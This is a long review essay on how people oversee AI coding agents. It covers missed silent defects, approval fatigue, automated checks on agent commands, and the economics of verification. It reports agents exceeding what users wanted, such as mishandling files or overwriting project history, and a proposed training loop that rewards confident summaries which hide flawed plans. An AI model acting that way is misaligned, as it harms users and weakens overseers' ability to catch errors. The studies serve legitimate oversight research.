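A plant operator can compare a temperature with its target, but a request such as "add a booking page" has many acceptable results, so no screen can show a single correct result to compare with the actual one. Mistakes also tend to look like good work. Faulty code may run, and a report with an invented source may read as smoothly as an accurate one. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used agents, and 51 percent said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

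The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the job finished. A company can separate these roles by having a colleague review the work, but someone working alone with an agent has to fill both.

The job is in one respect easier than an operator's, because an agent that asks for permission waits for the answer, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Most of Bainbridge's worries about a person having to take over suddenly therefore do not apply, unless the agent has done something that cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a password to a stranger.

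Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at the researchers' own large technology company, so their habits may not be typical. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, when they wrote standing instructions, set limits and agreed on a plan. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

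Afterwards they reviewed the result, often taking shortcuts. Some relied on the agent's plan to tell them what it had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But an agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only what somebody thought to test. They also had to read more after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else while making it.

### A defect that the tests miss

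*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an agent's work is wrong when it passes the available checks. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most of them self-described intermediate programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not detect in two. The experimenters warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

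One program, for example, had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's code left out the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would, because the total should be zero.

One participant's last task produced no usable result, which left 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39 percent. The other 43 attempts failed for these reasons:

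| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not one that the defect affected | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task. But they did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 attempts, so a log of their activity would have made most of them look diligent.

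After 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have been more informative, but only when comparing answers from the same person. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

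Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the code, so the figures do not show that slower reviewers would catch more. Programming skill probably matters, since beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

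A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts (50 percent) when it came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people made those 11 attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40 percent. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

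Learning what they had missed may have had a more lasting effect on participants. Halfway through, they saw which of their first three solutions had worked. They fixed 28 percent of silent defects before this and 51 percent afterwards. More of their checks addressed the requirements of the task, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain the improvement as well as feedback could, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. In ordinary work, people seldom find out so soon what they missed.

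The 39 percent is not an estimate of what professional teams catch. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. Someone responsible for a real product might take more care, but would also have to review much larger changes than the participants did.

### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewing the finished code does not reveal everything an agent did, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the program. Many agents therefore ask the user to approve commands before running them. People who receive many requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem developers call approval fatigue.

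Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. This does not prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless and the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes.

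Planting dangerous commands provides a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of an ordinary one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that allows or blocks actions.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
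|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check let through, rather than six, which suggests that the two tended to miss the same commands.

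Testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better.

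An earlier version of the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

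Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70 percent) than among those who knew of none (43 percent). The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved.

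Uninformative permission requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. People may also approve requests because they are tired or have a deadline, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, so software that predicts a user's wishes from past approvals may get them wrong.

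### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extended this concern from single sessions to whole careers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities it requires. Users have to pursue a goal, follow a long stream of actions and judge each request as an expert would. When they are tired, they approve requests without reading them and lose track of the situation, and they eventually lose the skill to judge the work. A company that relies on these users for safety would be less protected the longer it did so.

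This position paper reports no experiment of its own. The research it cites supports the short-term effects well, including complacency and the loss of situation awareness. Evidence for the long-term loss of skill is much thinner. It includes the disputed Polish colonoscopy study and a study of brain activity in 54 people writing essays, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, regard as suggestive at most. Both studies involved people who used AI to do a task, but the claim is about people who oversee AI. Someone who reads an agent's code attentively every day might even learn from it. To find out whether overseeing AI erodes skill, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and compare them with people who still do the work themselves.

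Mitchell and her colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop in training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's plans are flawed, and tired users approve 98 percent of plans with a short, confident summary but only 90 percent of those with a list of risks. If a developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries even though the plans are no better. Users will then find flaws harder to spot. The paper does not show that this has happened. Developers could guard against it by having someone independently check a sample of approvals before using them for training.

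One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Research on calculators gives the objection some support. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. But students using a calculator still have to formulate the problem themselves, and generative AI can do that for them.

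Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The reply is that these help, but people rarely study explanations closely, and no interface can make up for a working session that is too long. The last objection is that people will not need to oversee AI systems that reliably do what their users intend. Mitchell and her colleagues respond that nobody has shown such systems can be built, and that training on the ratings of worn-out users will not produce them.

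Anthropic's test suggests responding to overseers' fatigue differently, by no longer asking them about every command. Mitchell and her colleagues would use automated checks mainly where no judgment is needed. The check in Anthropic's test had to judge what the user wanted, yet it caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

### Learning to program with an AI assistant

An overseer has to recognise bad code, and many programmers now learn to do this while working with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI affects learning, in research connected with Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which was new to all of them. Half could consult a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

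Programmers who used the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers who used the assistant were not significantly faster. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by acting on it and seeing the results.

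Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
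| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who worked without AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. People took the quiz immediately afterwards, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because the user has less to think about, but they did not test an agent.

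Other experiments had mostly similar results. Turkish students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot also did worse on a later exam. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles improved by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 when AI help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. This evidence is weak because even the largest difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

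### When checking wastes effort

Checking every step of a reliable agent can take more time than it is worth. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a careful user spends 15 seconds on each request and catches 60 percent of the harmful ones. On average, the user must read about 16,700 requests, which takes 69 hours, to catch one. Those hours are worthwhile if they prevent the loss of a company's customer records, but not if they prevent the loss of a file that anyone can restore.

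A user who can tell which requests are risky can catch harmful ones with much less reading. If all the harmful requests are among the 2 percent that involve live systems, passwords or irreplaceable data, reading only those takes less than an hour and a half for each harmful request caught. Some developers already work roughly this way. Those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues let agents work freely on prototypes, while one developer approved every line that would become part of a larger system.

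Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it depends on them noticing when something is wrong. A safer way to reduce approval requests is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can affect, though its protection depends on its settings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut requests by 84 percent.

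### Evidence for the remedies

Deliberate friction, which makes people think before they accept an AI's work, has some experimental support. People who had to make their own choice before seeing a simulated AI's advice on meals accepted less bad advice. With a coding agent, the user might have to name the requirement most likely to fail and test it before approving the code. That would address the most common failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not try it. Designers would have to reserve such a step for important decisions, because adding it to every request would make approval fatigue worse.

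Users seem willing to examine clearer plans, judging by how often Claude Code users reject them. But the agent may not follow a good plan, and an interface that spelled out an AI's assumptions made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Clearer permissions look more promising. In a study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. When the software offered narrower choices, such as allowing email only to one company's addresses, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often, and such limits still apply after the user stops paying attention.

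Rotating people between tasks could plausibly prevent the decline Anthropic saw during long sessions, and rest restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers. But rotation would not be enough by itself, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The case for practice without AI is stronger for learners than for experts. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that beginners learn more by solving their own errors, but their experiment cannot show how much practice an experienced programmer needs to stay competent. About half the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed already work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Employers who require such practice may have trouble enforcing it, since 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study used it anyway.

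Showing people the errors they missed may help more than any of these, given the improvement in the second half of *Looks Fine to Me*. An employer could plant known defects in an agent's work and then tell reviewers which ones they missed. To separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, researchers would need to give the results to a random half of reviewers and compare how many new defects each half caught. They would also need to count how much correct code each half rejected.

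Automated checks have the best results so far, at least against plainly dangerous commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users often have little or no control over these checks, and that commercial agents may offer no other alternative to constant requests. The checks also bring back the problem of takeover. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user, who may not have read a request for hours, then has to judge requests from an agent that is already behaving unusually.

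## The economics of the remaining human work

Bainbridge noted that workers whose skilled jobs had shrunk to monitoring might insist on keeping their old pay. Employers will pay more for the remaining work when mistakes in it do more damage and when fewer people can do it. Automation can change both factors, so the remaining work may become more or less valuable.

### When one weak step spoils the product

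In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed on the space shuttle Challenger, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described products that a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin. If *q* is the share of a product's value that survives one worker's task, a team of *n* workers produces on average

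output = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where *B* is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015) works this out for a team of ten with *B* = 1. If every worker has a quality of 0.99, the team produces 9.04 out of a possible 10. At 0.95 it produces 5.99, and at 0.90 only 3.49. Nine workers at 0.99 and one at 0.5 would produce about 4.6.

Suppose ten workers each do one task at a quality of 0.90, and their employer then automates nine of the tasks at 0.99. Before the change, raising the quality of the tenth task by one percentage point added 0.39 percent of the product's full value. Afterward, the same improvement adds 0.91 percent, or 2.4 times as much, although the task itself has not changed.

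Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that automating one task gives a worker more time for the others, which they call the "focus" mechanism. Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and *h* hours on a task give it a quality of *h* / (*h* + 1). A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.67, the same as the worker achieves in two hours.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Quality of the product |
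|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 4 | none | none | 0.20 |

The machine does the job no better than the worker, but together they make a better product than either does alone. Full automation saves the worker's wage but loses all of that improvement.

One machine can also make another worth buying. Suppose a product's value is $100 multiplied by the quality of each of its two steps, and both steps have a quality of 0.5. A $25 machine raises the quality of one step to 0.9. Buying one machine increases the product's value from $25 to $45, so the firm loses $5 after paying for the machine. Buying two increases the value to $81, so the firm gains $6. A firm may therefore automate nothing for years and then automate several tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts overstate job losses if they simply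 add up how many of a job's tasks AI could do.

The number of workers needed also depends on demand. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that there might instead be less work and fewer people doing it. If each lawyer could serve ten times as many clients but the number of clients only tripled, firms would need 30 percent as many lawyers. Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once an employer can credibly threaten to automate the rest of the job.

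The focus mechanism also assumes that people do a task better when they have more time for it. That is plausible for a negotiation or a difficult diagnosis, but only partly true for monitoring. People in the Parasuraman experiments monitored better when they had no other tasks, yet Mackworth's watchers also had only one task and still got worse.

### Who else could do the work

A task can be vital and still pay badly if almost anyone can do it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks that each worker must be able to do, so the hardest task determines who qualifies. Automating the easier tasks makes the job more demanding, so fewer people qualify and pay rises, while automating the harder ones lets more people qualify and pay falls.

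Their main example compares two groups of American clerks whose routine tasks computers took over. The wages are adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers mostly removed | Easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder ones, such as checking prices against rules |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
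| Typical hourly wage, 1980 and 2018 | $13.07 and $18.17 | $14.30 and $12.43 |
| Number of workers, 1980 and 2018 | 1.62 million and 1.11 million | 0.54 million and 1.48 million |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in a task's description were, which is crude but does predict wages. The comparison cannot rule out other causes. For instance, growth in warehousing probably created many jobs for inventory clerks. Higher demand alone should have raised the clerks' wages, but their wages fell, which suggests that the job had also become easier to enter.

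Pay for reviewing an AI system's work could be high or low, depending on the expertise required. Few people understand a diagnosis well enough to reject it. But if the employer only wants somebody to click "approve", almost anyone qualifies and the pay will be low, even where a missed error could kill someone. Employers can also change which tasks each job includes. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that pay depends on a job's most expert task, and that a senior job can survive while the junior role that used to include the automated task disappears.

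### When checking stops paying

A reviewer also has to decide how much effort to make, knowing that a check may miss the error. If *p* is the error rate, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss the reviewer bears if one gets through, and *c* the cost of a check, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check costs the reviewer 50 cents and catches 70 percent of errors, and a missed error costs the reviewer $100. If the system makes an error in 2 percent of cases, each check saves $1.40 on average, which is more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 0.2 percent, a check saves only 14 cents. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 0.7 percent, so someone who checks a better system less may be neither biased nor complacent.

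This is efficient if the $100 is the whole loss, but often the reviewer bears only part of it. A clerk who approves a wrong refusal of benefits, for example, loses much less than the applicant. Suppose an error costs $1,000 in total, of which the reviewer still bears $100. If the employer replaces a system that errs in 2 percent of cases with one that errs in 0.7 percent, the reviewer stops checking.

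| | Old system, checked | New system, unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Average cost to the reviewer, including checks | $1.10 | $0.70 |
| Average cost to everyone, including checks | $6.50 | $7.00 |

The new system makes about a third as many errors, but more errors reach the public because the reviewer stops checking, so the total cost rises. If the reviewer had kept checking, the total would have fallen to $2.60. A reviewer who bore the full $1,000 cost of each uncaught error would keep checking until the error rate fell to 0.07 percent. The irony disappears if the new system is good enough, since at an error rate of 0.2 percent the total cost is $2 even without checks.

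In practice, reviewers can vary how long they check a draft, which changes the result. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to fix it. A missed error adds ten hours of work later. Under these assumptions, checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. A reviewer who knows the error rate should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10 percent contain an error, and about 4 minutes if 2 percent do. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate system therefore saves time, but it does not improve the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85 percent and checking is no longer worthwhile.

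Reviewers who overestimate the system's accuracy do worse. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong and the reviewer believes that 1 percent are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes so many later repairs that the total time rises by 33.5 minutes. An employer would also have to check many drafts to learn that checking is unnecessary, since being 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent would require 352 drafts in a row without an error.

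People seem to engage more with an AI system's output when checking takes less effort or when the consequences of a mistake are more obvious, according to research described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the best amount of checking falls as the reviewer's queue grows, because each minute spent checking one item delays everything behind it.

### Recruiters and radiologists

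In a field experiment Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported in 2022, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with either a better or a worse AI system. According to Margondai and colleagues, recruiters with the better system read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those whose system was deliberately imperfect.

The incentive calculation explains why the first group read less carefully, but their worse performance is harder to explain. In Lijo's model, reviewers who know the error rate never do worse with a better system, and in the simpler model above they do so only within a narrow range of error rates. The recruiters may have trusted the system too much or had too little to lose from a bad choice. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some recruiters the system's true error rate and paying others more for accuracy.

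In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found almost the opposite mistake. They gave radiologists an AI system's predictions, but the radiologists' performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as an independent second opinion, although both were based on the same image. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a disease, and a shadow on the image quadruples the odds, raising the chance to 31 percent. A radiologist who counts the shadow again because the AI's prediction also reflects it will estimate 64 percent.

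A reviewer's wish to save effort cannot explain this result, because accepting the AI's answer would have been easier. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

AI systems have improved greatly since these two experiments, but people have still had trouble combining their judgment with a system's. In a 2024 study that Margondai and colleagues describe, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In the same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, most of them on older systems. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. When the person was better than the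 AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. As AI improves, the combination will fall short on more tasks unless employers change what they ask the person to do.

Lijo's own experiment, published in October 2026, used an AI reviewer in place of a person to check briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked nearly everything or nearly nothing, switching close to the rate at which checking became worthwhile. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none before. This is not evidence about people, but it shows that a wrong belief about the error rate is enough, without boredom,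 to produce faster and worse work.

### Training that no firm wants to pay for

Reviewers usually learn their trade by doing junior work. When a firm automates that work, it saves on wages immediately, but it also trains fewer people who could later check the machine's output.

Apprenticeships traditionally covered the cost of training through low pay. Suppose a trainee does work worth $60,000 a year and takes up $20,000 of a senior colleague's time. The firm breaks even if it pays the trainee $40,000. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the trainee's work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, which would have to charge the trainee $15,000 a year to break even. Students pay for training, but many people could not afford these fees, and minimum-wage laws generally prevent employers from charging them.

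A firm has less reason to invest in training when employees can leave once trained and it can hire people its competitors have trained. Each firm therefore gains by cutting its own training, while much of the harm falls on other employers and on clients who depend on competent reviewers. A hospital that kept its trainees for their whole careers would have a better reason to pay for their training.

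Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, find that cheaper technology makes people better off in an economy where they are already learning a lot, partly because they learn more, but can lead to a "human-capital trap" where they are learning little. They propose combining a tax on the profits from automation with a subsidy for keeping skills up to date.

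### Is verification the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on economic growth as AI makes other work cheap. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which in their model is

(expert's wage × time until the outcome is known) / expert's experience.

The time it takes to discover a mistake ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for some investment decisions. More computing power makes automation cheaper but not verification, so more and more tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms will automate many of these tasks anyway because, like the reviewer who bears $100 of a $1,000 loss, they bear only part of the loss when something goes wrong.

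The conclusion depends on several assumptions, including Catalini and colleagues' assumption that people gain experience only by doing routine work or practising. In the simplest version of their model, halving the time people spend on these activities eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of verification. Practice on simulators could prevent this, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators.

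The paper also assumes that AI systems checking one another miss so many of the same errors that the checks create false confidence, and it does not measure the size of this effect. Research on pairs of AI models has found shared errors, but automated checks can still catch far more than people do, as they did in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

The argument is also partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues no longer count a check as verification once somebody turns it into a measurable procedure, such as a software test. Only the checking that nobody has automated is left, and that will naturally seem scarce. They also point out that experts' corrections become training data, which helps automate the experts' own work. Scarcity may therefore move from one kind of checking to another without increasing overall.

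Good evidence shows that checking can limit the gains from AI. In 2025 OpenAI said that its models could complete a set of professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once experts had reviewed the results and redone the failures. If experts took the same time to review every result, even a model that never failed could have made the work at most 3.6 times as fast. The effect of checking depends on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) observes that a tool can pay for itself under full review when checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as in copying details out of documents, but not when checking takes almost as much effort as making the decision.

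*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) shows how quickly more output can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose software can check 20 percent of a firm's output and staff have time to check half of the rest, so the firm checks 60 percent in total. If AI doubles the output but staff time stays the same, the share falls to 40 percent. If software can check everything, the share stays at 100 percent as output grows.

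Gan looked for this kind of pressure at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident. This fits the theory, although recruiting many inexperienced reviewers would produce the same pattern.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers since late 2022. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied about 65 million workers and found that junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell by about 9 percent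 relative to other firms within six quarters. This decline came mainly from slower hiring, and senior employment showed no similar change.

Other evidence casts doubt on AI as the cause. Gan cites a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, who point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are often the easiest to do from home. When they accounted for remote work, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often disappeared. Gan's own analysis found that office jobs that mostly involve producing work rather than judging it had grown more slowly since 2012, with no change in the trend after 2022. A test for a drop in young people's employment found none, though the data did not cover hiring directly. In Denmark, a study of 25,000 workers found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after people began using them.

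Junior hiring has probably weakened in some American occupations, but it is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Even a clear effect of AI would not yet show a shortage of competent reviewers. In Gan's model, a shortage appears only years after hiring falls. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior members, 33 of whom leave each year, and a beginner needs ten years to replace one. If firms halve their hiring of beginners, there are still 1,000 senior members ten years later. After another ten years there are about 860, and the number eventually falls to 500. If firms then hired more beginners, the first of them would take ten years to qualify.
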